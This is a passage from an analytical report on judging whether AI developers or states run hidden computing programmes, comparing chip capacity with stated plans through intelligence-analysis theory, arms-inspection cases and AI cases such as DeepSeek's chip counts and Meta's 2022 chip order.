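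Some theorists of international relations nevertheless infer intentions largely from capabilities. Yarhi-Milo describes two versions of their reasoning. In the first, states can never be sure of one another's intentions, so they must assume the worst about any state powerful enough to harm them. In the second, a military build-up is expensive, and a state with peaceful aims would be less willing to pay for it. The second version applies only weakly to computing. Missiles have few uses besides war, but chips can earn money, so buying many of them doesn't require an unusual motive.

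Yarhi-Milo compared such theories with what governments did in three cases: Britain's assessments of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and the Carter and Reagan administrations' assessments of the Soviet Union. She used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, as well as interviews. Intelligence organisations repeatedly inferred intentions from the weapons they counted. Political leaders relied more on personal meetings and on what they already believed. Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped change his mind about Soviet intentions, while his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, did not revise his view despite Soviet concessions that involved significant sacrifices.

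She explains the difference partly by how intelligence organisations work. They devote most of their resources to things they can count and track, and they rely on that same expertise when asked about intentions. Analysts of computing could easily do the same, because they have good methods for counting cooling towers and estimating chips but hardly any for finding out what a board of directors has decided. If asked about the board's decision, they may answer with an estimate of chips.

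Inferring intent from capacity can go wrong, as it did for the British Chiefs of Staff, who throughout the 1930s judged the likelihood of war mainly by the progress of German rearmament. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready before January 1942, but Germany invaded Poland in September 1939. Even a correct estimate of when Germany would be fully prepared could not have shown whether Hitler would wait until then.

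Yarhi-Milo also found circular reasoning in the American estimates. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet capabilities, then used those estimates to infer Soviet intentions. The same can happen with a data centre. Suppose the best estimate of its IT power is 100 MW, the plausible range is 71 to 140 MW, and the stated plan needs 100 MW. An analyst who already suspects the owner may choose 140 MW, then cite the resulting 40% surplus as a reason for suspicion. An analyst who trusts the owner and chooses 71 MW would find a shortfall.

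Jervis's best-known hypothesis is that people tend to perceive what they expect, especially when the evidence is ambiguous. He cites an experiment in which people took longer to recognise playing cards with the suits and colours reversed, and sometimes mistook them for normal cards at first. He thinks this can be rational, because nobody can interpret facts without some theory, and a well-supported theory should survive a few observations that don't fit it. He argues that Winston Churchill fitted each Nazi action into his existing view just as Neville Chamberlain did, and that being right about Hitler does not show that Churchill used the evidence better.

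Bayes' rule gives existing beliefs a similar role, as the prior. An observer's expectations become a problem when they also determine the likelihood ratios. A suspicious analyst may say that a surplus shows the developer is hiding something and that the lack of one shows the developer is good at hiding, so that no result could count in the developer's favour. *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, another chapter of Heuer's book, advises analysts to make their assumptions explicit and to ask whether different ones would lead to different conclusions. Writing down both likelihoods before looking at the result would help with this.

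People also tend to forget that evidence for their theory may fit other theories equally well. In 1940, the British and Norwegians detected German ships moving towards Norway but expected them to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic. The ships' early course was consistent with either a breakout or an invasion. Jervis thinks the observers' interpretation was reasonable but they should have been less confident in it. He adds that the longer the routes to two destinations coincide, the more information an observer needs to tell where the ships are going.

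Hidden programmes and ordinary expansion look alike for a long time. Both begin with land, electricity and chips, and both may leave the chips idle for months. They differ only once customers arrive or fail to arrive, or when the power readings do not match the developer's account. Photographs taken during construction, however many there are, will mostly show what the two have in common.

According to Jervis, observers also tend to overestimate how hostile other states are and how centralised and coordinated their behaviour is. China's building boom could easily encourage both mistakes. Competing local governments were behind many of the hundreds of new data centres across several provinces, but in satellite images the centres might look like a single national programme. Xi Jinping rebuked local officials for overinvestment, asking whether every province really had to develop AI and computing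 power.

Jervis also points out that governments learn about one another mainly through foreign ministries, so they tend to mistake the foreign ministry's view for that of the whole government. Nazi Germany's diplomats misled foreign governments in this way, often because they did not know Hitler's plans themselves. Similarly, a developer's stated plan may come from its press office or investor-relations staff. If the plan conflicts with the number of chips, the company may be lying, or its spokespeople may not know what the engineers have ordered.

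Jervis offers his list as hypotheses, supported by selected historical cases and psychological experiments, and warns that findings about individuals should be applied to organisations only with great care. Yarhi-Milo has more systematic evidence of what observers rely on when they judge an adversary's intentions, but she deliberately did not ask whether they judged correctly, so her study leaves open which kinds of evidence they ought to rely on.

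### When to ask and when to act

The probability of a hidden programme does not by itself tell an observer what to do. That also depends on the cost of each possible mistake. If p is the probability that the programme exists, M the benefit of taking some measure when it does, and F the harm of taking the same measure against an innocent developer, the measure is worthwhile if

p × M > (1 − p) × F

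which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

F is small for a letter asking the developer to explain its spare capacity. Suppose the harm of troubling an innocent developer is 1 unit, and the chance of uncovering a real programme is worth 25. The threshold is then 1/26, or about 4%. In the example, the surplus raised the probability from 2% to 5%, which is just enough to justify a letter.

Closing the site or imposing sanctions would do much more good against a real programme and much more harm to an innocent developer. If the benefit is 100 units and the harm 400, the threshold is 80%. The 84% in the example would exceed it, but none of the other results in the table of assumptions would. The observer should therefore find out whether those assumptions hold before taking either step, starting with a letter, which takes little effort.

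These costs are illustrative, like the probabilities, and people will disagree about them. A company that is falsely accused can lose customers and investors, and an inspection may expose its trade secrets. The harm can go further between states. Jervis describes how a state that does not realise that others fear it can mistake their defensive measures for hostility, which leads to self-fulfilling prophecies. A government wrongly accused of having a secret AI programme might decide that it needs one. The accuser would also find it harder to persuade anyone next time, when the evidence might be better.

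A missed programme could be much worse if it produced a dangerous system or gave one state a decisive military advantage, because the result might be irreversible. Other parties to an agreement might also abandon it once they learned that someone had cheated undetected. Anyone who expects harm on that scale will give M a very high value and want to act at a much lower probability. If M were 10,000 units instead of 100, the threshold for sanctions would fall from 80% to about 4%, and the surplus alone would justify them.

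Jervis recognises this reasoning and concludes that leaders who overestimate others' hostility would not necessarily further their own aims by correcting the tendency, since trusting an enemy may do more harm than provoking a friend. But the threshold already reflects that difference. An observer who both exaggerates the probability of a programme and lowers the threshold double-counts the harm of missing one, and will accuse more innocent developers than even a very cautious policy would require.

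Asking a detailed question also carries some risk, because it can reveal which site the observer is watching and what made it look suspicious. A guilty developer could use that knowledge to improve its concealment. A general request sent to every large developer on the same date would reveal much less and would not single anyone out as a suspect.

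## How the same inference fared in weapons inspections

Arms inspectors compared what states possessed with what they said they needed long before anyone applied the method to AI chips. Four well-documented cases concern Iraq's purchases of growth medium for bacteria, Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, Iraq's aluminium tubes and Japan's stock of plutonium. The comparison helped to expose a secret weapons programme in the growth medium case, but in the case of the tubes it led analysts to believe in a programme that did not exist.

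### Iraq's growth medium

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its biological and chemical weapons and set up a commission of inspectors, UNSCOM, to make sure it did. Iraq declared that it had never had biological weapons, only a research programme that employed ten people from 1986 to 1990 and produced ten papers. But a state import agency had bought a large quantity of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq said the medium was for hospitals, which use it to diagnose infections.

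UNSCOM compared the purchase with what hospitals needed. According to the United Nations (1995), Iraq declared that its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, but the agency had imported nearly 39,000 kg in 1988 alone. The manufacturer guaranteed the material for only four or five years. Hospitals would have used no more than 1,000 kg in five years, so Iraq had imported at least 39 times what they needed. Even if Iraq had understated hospital use tenfold, the import would still have been nearly four times what they needed.

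The packaging and the types of medium didn't suit hospitals either. Hospitals normally buy medium in packages of 1 kg or less, because it spoils quickly once opened, but this medium came in drums of 25 to 100 kg. The agency had not bought the types that hospitals used most, and the types it had bought were suitable for growing the bacteria that cause anthrax and botulism, which Iraq's military researchers had studied. Iraq called the purchase a one-off mistake, but UNSCOM found evidence of further purchases in 1989 and 1990. The health ministry had meanwhile kept buying small packages through its own import office.

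Inspectors found only about 22 tonnes of the medium. Iraq said it had sent the other 17 tonnes to hospitals, where rioters destroyed it and all the paperwork after the war. By this account, every hospital that received the medium was in a region that later had riots, and nobody had tried to use the tonnes still in store to replace what was lost. Iraq presented documents to prove some of the deliveries, then admitted that it had "recreated" the documents.

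UNSCOM had sources other than Iraq for the quantities. It wrote to several governments in December 1994, and Israel supplied papers on the sale of ten tonnes by the British company Oxoid, according to the news agency JTA. Inspectors also interviewed more than 50 Iraqis. By February 1995 they had concluded that Iraq had produced biological weapons, according to UN extracts in the Federation of American Scientists' *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*. UNSCOM's public report in April was more cautious and found "a high risk" that Iraq had used some of its purchases to make biological agents. It also cited equipment, such as a dryer that could produce particles of the right size for spreading a biological agent but not for the pesticide Iraq claimed to be making.

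On July 1, 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for an offensive programme, but denied putting them into weapons. It withdrew that denial on August 17, ten days after General Hussein Kamel, who had run many of the weapons programmes, left the country. According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), Iraq then said it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads. The Iraq Survey Group (2004), which investigated Iraq's weapons after the American-led invasion of 2003, concluded that Iraq had filled munitions with biological agents by 1991.

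The comparison had correctly indicated that Iraq was hiding production, but it could not show whether Iraq had put the product into bombs. It is also hard to know how much the comparison contributed to Iraq's confession. UNSCOM's final report gave the import evidence much of the credit, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*. But Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, had already offered in May to discuss the biological programme if the prospects for lifting sanctions improved.

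UNSCOM never worked out how much biological agent Iraq had made. The United Nations (1999) gave up on a full balance of biological materials because neither side of the balance had a firm basis. A discrepancy of 39 to one was large enough to reveal the programme, even though the inspectors' figures were too poor to measure the programme's size.

### Iran's plant at Fordow

On September 21, 2009, Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, that it was building a second uranium enrichment plant. Iran called it a pilot plant that would enrich uranium to at most 5%, a level suitable for reactor fuel. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed that their intelligence services had been watching the site, which was inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. President Obama said that the plant's "size and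 configuration" did not fit a peaceful programme, according to the White House's *Obama, Sarkozy, and Brown on Iranian Nuclear Facility*.

IAEA inspectors visited in October and verified that Iran was building the plant for 16 groups of centrifuges, with about 3,000 machines in total. It had not yet installed any. Centrifuges raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and engineers measure the work this takes in separative work units (SWU), as described in Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*. If N centrifuges each do s units a year, a task that needs W units takes

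T = W / (N × s)

years. A bomb needs uranium of much higher enrichment than a power reactor does, but the reactor needs tonnes of fuel every year and the bomb only tens of kilograms of uranium. The reactor therefore requires far more work in total. The U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility* gives a useful comparison: Iran had designed its main plant at Natanz for 54,000 centrifuges, to supply regular fuel reloads to a single power station at Bushehr.

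If each centrifuge does 2 SWU a year, the 54,000 machines would supply 108,000 SWU, enough for a year's fuel for Bushehr, and Fordow's 3,000 machines would supply 6,000. Assuming a bomb takes about 5,000 SWU, Fordow would need 18 years to make one year's fuel for Bushehr, but only ten months to make enough uranium for a bomb. If each machine does only 0.8 SWU a year, the times become 45 years and 25 months. These are round numbers, but no realistic output would have made Fordow a useful source of fuel for a power station.

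Experts agreed less about whether Iran's Fordow enrichment plant was the right size for making bombs. In The White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), an official called 3,000 centrifuges "the right size" for a bomb or two a year. Iran Watch's *Fordow's Nuclear Potential* (2009) calculated that Iran's existing centrifuges would take two years to produce enough uranium for one bomb, and would have to work four times as fast to match the American projection. Barzashka, in *Calculating the Capacity of Fordow*, reported that she and Ivan Oelrich had found the plant not well sized for either a commercial or a military programme, and suspected that it was one of several. Albright and Brannan, in *Critique of Recent Bulletin of Atomic Scientists article* (2009), disputed the claim that the plant was too small for weapons.

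Iran, however, had described Fordow as a backup for Natanz, not as a fuel source for a power station. Its letter to the IAEA said that Natanz was under threat of military attack and that Fordow was a "contingency enrichment plant", built so that enrichment could continue if Natanz were hit. Fordow's planned 3,000 centrifuges were about three-quarters of the 3,936 that were enriching uranium at Natanz in November 2009, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), though they look far too few to back up the 54,000 planned there. Iran's explanation therefore fits the size of the plant fairly well, and also gives a reason for building it inside a mountain.

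It gives a less convincing reason for keeping the plant secret from the IAEA. Iran said it began the plant in the second half of 2007, at a site its defence authorities had already prepared. Satellite images showed construction there from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006, but they do not refute Iran's account, since the earlier work could have been on the shelter rather than the plant. Several governments alleged that the plant's design also dated from 2006, and the IAEA asked to see the original drawings and interview the designers.

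The American question-and-answer document was more cautious than Obama. It acknowledged that Iran could use the plant for centrifuge research as well as for weapons-grade uranium, and it maintained the earlier American assessment that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003. The plant's size ruled out supplying power stations, but not every peaceful use.

Later evidence has made the suspicion more plausible without settling it. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Conversion of Fordow* reproduces a plan of the tunnels from Iran's nuclear archive and connects the site with the former weapons programme. That connection would fit the construction between 2002 and 2004. In 2024, Iran told the IAEA that it would install about 1,400 more advanced centrifuges at Fordow. Albright (2024) estimated in *Iran's Recent Increase in Enrichment Capacity at the Fordow Enrichment Plant*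 that they would increase the plant's capacity about 3.6 times, so the 3,000 machines of 2009 did not set a lasting limit on the building's capacity.

The IAEA's firmest finding was that Iran had reported the plant late, and this did not depend on the plant's purpose. Iran had agreed in 2003 to report any new nuclear facility as soon as it decided to build one. Even by its own dates, Iran reported this plant about two years after deciding to build it.

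### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In 2001 American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of high-strength aluminium alloy. Iraq had declared a programme to build short-range rockets, which could use such tubes. But UN sanctions forbade it to buy them for any purpose, so it had reason to lie about the purchase whatever the tubes were for. According to a book passage in National Review, an Iraqi agent tried to recover a seized shipment by claiming the tubes were for racing-car parts in Lebanon.

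Analysts could measure the tubes precisely, and all the agencies agreed that Iraq could modify them to make centrifuge rotors. The CIA thought the tubes' dimensions matched a published centrifuge design from the 1950s. In October 2002, the agencies' joint assessment called the tubes, along with Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and machine tools, "compelling evidence" that Saddam Hussein was rebuilding his programme to enrich uranium for bombs.

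Experts at the Department of Energy, which was responsible for American centrifuge enrichment, thought the tubes were probably for the rockets. The Institute for Science and International Security (2003) recounts that the CIA rejected this explanation because it considered the tubes unsuitable for rockets. According to the joint assessment, Iraq had also agreed to pay a premium price, which suggested an unusually important use. But Brookings reports that an American manufacturer had quoted the Department of Energy a higher price for the same tubes than Iraq had negotiated.

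The CIA consulted a group of outsiders from Oak Ridge National Laboratory who had built centrifuges, and they judged the tubes better suited to nuclear use than to anything else. That supported the view that the tubes would work in a centrifuge, but the agencies needed to know why Iraq was buying them. Tubes that suit both rockets and centrifuges have little of what Heuer calls diagnosticity, because they do little to show which use the buyer intended. The same is true of a buyer's false story when sanctions would have blocked the purchase for either use.

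The agencies settled the disagreement by a vote. About ten of them had one vote each, and the CIA won with the support of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and several military services. The Departments of Energy and State dissented. The Department of Energy had the most experience with centrifuges, but its vote counted no more than any other agency's. Its dissent also did little to weaken the overall conclusion, because the department agreed on other grounds that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

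UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, having been out of the country since 1998. By March 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei had reported no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything but rockets. The invasion began that month. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the information the agencies had before the war already indicated that the tubes were for rockets.

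### Japan's plutonium

For decades, Japan has paid for chemical plants to separate plutonium from its spent reactor fuel, intending to mix the plutonium into new fuel. The Japan Times (2017) reported that Japan was then the only country without nuclear weapons to pursue this commercially. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) says that the country holds no plutonium without a specific purpose, and since 2018 it has asked the plutonium's owners to publish each year their plans for using it.

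Japan had about 44.4 tonnes of plutonium at the end of 2024, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Status of plutonium management in Japan in 2024* (2025). It used none that year, and the Japan Atomic Energy Commission expected it to use none in the financial year ending in March 2026. The Associated Press (2018) described an earlier stock of nearly 47 tonnes as enough for 6,000 bombs. At that rate, the 2024 stock would be enough for about 5,700.

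Relative to recent use, this surplus is far larger than Iraq's surplus of growth medium. Other countries have expressed concern but have generally accepted that the stock results from delays in Japan's fuel programme, which have been public for over twenty years. The stock reached 43.1 tonnes at the end of 2004, and *Japan's plutonium stockpile tops 43 tons* (2005) attributed the latest increase to the suspension of a project to burn plutonium in ordinary reactors. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 disrupted the programme again. Reducing the stock now depends on two unfinished plants at Rokkasho, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Japan Updates MOX Fuel Plans* (2025).

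About 35.8 of Japan's 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium are still in Britain and France, which separated it for Japan. A secret weapons programme would have to bring that plutonium to Japan before using it. The 8.6 tonnes already in Japan would be enough for about 1,100 bombs, but they are subject to IAEA inspection. According to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, Japan has also published its holdings every year since 1994 and submits the figures to the IAEA. The accounts are detailed enough that the government lowered its total for 2024 by about 0.05 tonnes to allow for radioactive decay.

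No evidence has emerged that Japan has diverted any of its separated plutonium to weapons, which supports the innocent explanation. Inspectors can establish that the plutonium is where Japan says it is, but not whether some officials also value it as a future weapons option. Public accounts can also become less useful. In *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as of Dec. 31, 2024)*, Matsukubo complains that the commission now combines the holdings of two organisations it once listed separately.

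### The conditions for success

The table compares the four cases on the conditions that seem most likely to explain their different results.

| Case | Limit on legitimate need | Material or equipment counted | Access to records | Question put to the suspect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraqi growth medium | Hospital use below 200 kg a year | 39 tonnes imported | Suppliers' papers, Iraqi declarations, interviews | Where are the missing 17 tonnes? | Correct: Iraq had a secret programme |
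| Fordow | Clear for reactor fuel, unclear for a backup or research plant | About 3,000 planned centrifuges | Site visit and Iran's design information | Why build it, and when did work start? | Correct about concealment, disputed about purpose |
| Aluminium tubes | Needs of the rocket programme, disputed among agencies | 60,000 tubes | Very limited until inspectors returned | None on the ground until inspectors returned | Wrong: the tubes were for rockets |
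| Japanese plutonium | Published fuel plans, often delayed | 44.4 tonnes | Annual accounts and IAEA inspection | How and when will the owners use it? | Innocent explanation accepted, no diversion found |

Counting was possible in all four cases, so the ability to count cannot explain why some inferences succeeded and others failed. American analysts knew the number, alloy and dimensions of the tubes but reached the wrong conclusion. They had no one in Iraq who could visit the rocket factory and ask to see its drawings and stores.

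The growth-medium case was strong mainly because legitimate need had a firm limit. Hospital use depends on the number of patients and tests, and Iraq's figures covered eight years, so UNSCOM could have badly misjudged the need and still found an enormous excess. At Fordow, the limit was equally firm for reactor fuel, but Iran gave a different purpose, for which there was no agreed size.

Iraq's answers to UNSCOM's follow-up questions were also valuable evidence. An honest ministry might have ordered far too much growth medium, but it would have had little reason to forge the delivery records. Iraq had to answer because the Security Council had ordered it to account for its weapons and sanctions would continue until it did. Japan's answers have instead weakened suspicion, because its accounts have been consistent with its visible delays for years.

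Four cases are too few to prove that these conditions are necessary. The sample is also biased, because it cannot include hidden programmes that the comparison missed. Inspectors in Iraq had unusual powers over a country that had just lost a war, and few governments or companies would grant such powers voluntarily.

### How far AI computing meets these conditions

Legitimate demand for AI computing has no agreed limit. A hospital treats a limited number of patients and a reactor burns a predictable amount of fuel, but a developer can always run more experiments. In the worked example of a developer's needs, the high estimate was nearly five times the low one. A surplus as large as Iraq's would be obvious despite that uncertainty, but a twofold or threefold surplus would not.

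Demand for computing also grows very quickly. If a developer's needs grew fourfold a year, as OpenAI's computing power did in 2024 and 2025, they would catch up with a 39-fold surplus in about two years and eight months. Iraq's hospitals had no comparable growth, and their culture medium would have expired long before they could use it. An AI developer that buys far more chips than it needs can more plausibly say it is buying for the future, although chips age too.

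Chips are fairly easy to count, but unlike growth medium, they aren't used up. If growth medium is missing, its owner has to explain where it went. A chip that has spent six months training a secret model is still in its rack and looks the same as before. In this respect chips are more like centrifuges, except that enrichment leaves traces. The IAEA's samples from Natanz contained uranium particles enriched to at most 4.4%, which was consistent with Iran's declared limit of 5%. Dust from a data centre would not show what the chips had computed.

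Records could fill part of this gap. Chip makers have sales records, as Oxoid did, and developers often keep logs of the jobs on their clusters. Outsiders have no general right to see those logs, so an observer who asks about a surplus may receive only a statement from the press office. No authority has a mandate like UNSCOM's in Iraq over a developer's whole computing capacity, though several proposals for inspecting AI data centres would create one.

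Without such a mandate, an analyst of AI computing is in much the same position as the Americans who examined the tubes in 2002. The hardware suits several purposes, honest owners have commercial reasons to say little, and nobody can visit the site to check. Requiring owners to report large clusters before building them would help even if the purpose of the clusters remained uncertain. An observer who found an unreported cluster could use its construction date to show that the owner had broken the rule, as the IAEA did at Fordow.

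## AI cases in which computing and statements did not match

Outsiders have several times found that an AI developer's chips did not seem to match what it had said about them. Later evidence explains some of these mismatches, though no AI case is as well documented as that of Iraq's growth medium.

### DeepSeek's 2,048 chips

In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V3, a language model that it described as comparable to the leading American ones. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained it on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. A month later, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800. This was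 about 24 times the number it reported using to train V3.

Both numbers could be right, because they measure different things. The 2,048 chips ran one job for about 57 days. The 50,000 were all the chips that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it, could use for trading, research, training and inference. DeepSeek had also written that its cost figure left out earlier research and experiments, so it had not claimed to own only 2,048 chips.

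The smaller number is plausible, and the run can be explained without assuming hidden chips. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the 6 × P × D formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek's 2.664 million chip-hours for this stage imply a utilisation of about 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak, slightly below what Meta reported for Llama 3.1. DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which has a higher peak, so utilisation against that peak was lower.

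Patel and colleagues warned that the larger number, 50,000 Hoppers, is not equivalent to 50,000 H100s. They counted about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and mentioned orders for many more H20s, a version that Nvidia weakened to comply with export rules. According to LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025), an H20 reaches 148 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, compared with 989 trillion for an H800. If the other 30,000 chips were H20s, the whole fleet was equivalent to about 24,500 H100s.

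Even so, DeepSeek's known work would not have used all of that fleet. If other research took between 3.4 and 9.4 times as much chip time as the final run, the range that Denain and Wu's three companies suggest, V3 and the research around it needed 12 to 29 million chip-hours. Serving customers took more. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces figures that DeepSeek published for one day in February 2025, when it used an average of 1,814 H800s for this, and 2,224 at the peak. A year at that average adds 16 million chip-hours. The total is 28 to 45 million, or 13% to 21% of what 24,500 H100-equivalents supply in a year. Trading, other models and chips that arrived late in the year may account for the rest.

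The estimate of DeepSeek's computing may have been wrong. NSDPI's *Deepseek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025), from an institute at the University of Virginia, called reports that DeepSeek had bought 50,000 Hoppers unsubstantiated. In July 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company had only about 20,000 H100-equivalents, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two, according to *DeepSeek* (2026), an article on the Serbian news site Naslovi.net. If that figure is right, DeepSeek would have had fewer than 10,000 before that spring, and its known work would have used a third to a half of them.

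Liang may not have counted High-Flyer's chips or any that DeepSeek rented, and a company accused of evading export controls has a reason to give a low figure. Patel and colleagues sell a more detailed version of their estimate, and the free part of their article does not include the evidence for it. The number of chips DeepSeek had in early 2025 remains uncertain by a factor of at least two.

One inference from DeepSeek's silence has not held up well. DeepSeek did not at first reveal how much computing it had used for R1, a reasoning model based on V3. Patel and colleagues thought it had left the number out because publishing it would reveal that the company had more chips than people believed. According to the figures DeepSeek later published in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it used 512 H800s for 198 hours on a preliminary version and 80 hours on R1 itself, plus 5,000 chip-hours to prepare data.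 That is about 147,000 chip-hours, or 5% of what V3 took. These are again DeepSeek's own figures and leave out experiments, but the work they cover would not have required a larger fleet than the one DeepSeek had already described.

### What DeepSeek's model files revealed

The type of chip matters as much as the number, because American export rules bar the best ones from China. In June 2025, American officials alleged that DeepSeek had obtained "large volumes" of H100s after the ban. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. Neither side published evidence that settled the matter.

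In February 2026, a senior American official made a second allegation, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, and that the chips were probably in its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The Straits Times' *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* reports that the official would not say how the government got this information. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of American chips from the model.

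In November 2026 the researcher Will DePue reported finding traces of the training chips in DeepSeek's model files. Kasanmascheff explains the method in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. Before training begins, software fills a model with random-looking numbers generated from a starting value, called a seed. It divides this work among parallel workers, whose number depends on the chip. If there are 48 workers, the first fills positions 1, 49 and 97, while the first of 40 workers fills positions 1, 41 and 81. Some of the original numbers survive training, such as those reserved for symbols that never occurred in the training data. Anyone who can recover the seed and the arrangement from the finished model can therefore tell what kind of chip generated the numbers.

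DePue then tested his results on real chips. An H100 reproduced the surviving numbers in V3, and a Blackwell B300 exactly reproduced 445 of the 469 rows he had selected from the newer V4-Flash. Neither chip could reproduce the other model's rows. The V3 result fits DeepSeek's original statement, since the H800 has the same computing power as the H100 and differs mainly in its connections. For the same reason, the test probably cannot distinguish an H800 from an H100.

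The V4-Flash result is strong evidence that someone created the model's starting values on a Blackwell. It is weaker evidence that DeepSeek trained the model on Blackwells, because a developer could move it to other chips after the first step. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) reports that DePue's group accepts this limit, and that the method cannot show where the chips were or how DeepSeek got access to them. Renting Blackwells abroad appears to be legal for a Chinese company. The official was therefore probably right about the type of chip, but there is no public evidence yet that the chips were in Inner Mongolia.

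DeepSeek's next cluster may produce a new mismatch. In September 2026, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* relayed a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek would use at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia for inference and had no current plans to train on them. Liang had said in July that training a model as large as the world's biggest would take about 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips, so the cluster would have at least four-fifths of that number. By November, OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식* mentioned industry talk that DeepSeek would begin training on the same type of chip at the end of the year.

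This is weak evidence that the inference plan was a cover story, because the plan came from unnamed sources rather than a declaration, and the later report is only a rumour. DeepSeek also clearly needs inference chips. OhmyNews reports that the company began limiting free users in November because it had too few chips and data centres to meet demand. If DeepSeek does train on some of the Huawei chips, a change of plan and deception would explain that equally well.

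### Meta's order in 2022

Meta ordered surplus chips before it had a plan for using them. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2024 that Meta had too little computing in 2022 to train the recommendation system behind Reels, its short-video service, and was struggling to catch up with TikTok. He said the company worked out how many chips it needed for Reels and its other feeds, then doubled the order in case a need arose that it could not yet foresee.

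Half of the order therefore had no stated purpose, public or private. Investors were complaining at the time about Meta's capital spending, which many of them connected with the metaverse, its project for shared virtual worlds. After ChatGPT appeared, Meta decided to develop large language models on a much bigger scale. By 2024 it was training the largest Llama 3.1 model on up to 16,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would take about 70 days to complete the run's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

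An analyst who learned of the order in 2022 might have concluded that Meta was secretly planning to train a leading language model. Two years later the forecast would have looked right, but the claim about Meta's intentions would have been wrong in 2022, when even Meta's internal documents would not have contained such a plan.

It is unclear how vague Meta's intention really was, for two reasons. Zuckerberg was describing a decision that had turned out extremely well, and people tend to remember such decisions as more deliberate than they were. Meta's researchers had also released OPT-175B in May 2022, after training it on 992 A100s, so somebody at the company could already have imagined what to do with more chips. Neither point suggests that Meta was hiding its intention.

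### Colossus 1 changes hands

xAI's plan for Colossus 1 in Memphis was widely known, but it was not a reliable guide to who would use the chips. xAI built the site to train its own Grok models, and trained them there before renting the site to Anthropic, a direct competitor.

Epoch AI estimated that, at the end of 2025, the site's capacity was 43% to 50% of all the computing xAI used and equivalent to up to 30% of Anthropic's. Photographs would not have shown the change of user, because the building, turbines and cooling equipment looked the same whoever rented the chips. The companies had no reason to hide the agreement and announced it themselves.

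*After the Hyperscalers*, a May 2026 commentary from Tech Jacks Solutions, notes that Anthropic intended to use the Colossus 1 site in Memphis for both training and inference but had not said how it would divide the chips between them. The commentary suggests watching the usage limits on Claude. If they did not change within a few months, Anthropic would probably be using Colossus 1 mainly for training. This test is weak because Anthropic treats its chips as one shared pool, so it could raise the limits with capacity from anywhere, and growing demand could keep them low even if every chip at Colossus 1 were used for inference.

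### A military complex near Beijing

Nobody has shown that a military complex near Beijing has any AI chips that need explaining. According to Grey Dynamics' *China’s Military Ambition Seen in World’s Largest Command Center*, satellite images cited in the press show the complex under construction about 20 miles southwest of the city. It covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon. Military experts expect it to replace the Chinese army's current command centre in the Western Hills.

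Webster, in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, suggests that the complex could also hide a data centre for developing artificial general intelligence (AI that could do any intellectual task a person can). He points to its size, tight security, reported signs of underground construction and a nearby lake that could supply cooling water. He reports finding no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there in a preliminary search that he describes as non-specialist.

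The images are therefore evidence of a large, guarded construction site, with some signs of work underground. The rest is conjecture, as Webster acknowledges. Each feature he lists is what one would expect of a hardened command centre. If a command centre without AI chips would look the same, the likelihood ratio is close to one, and the images should hardly change anyone's opinion.

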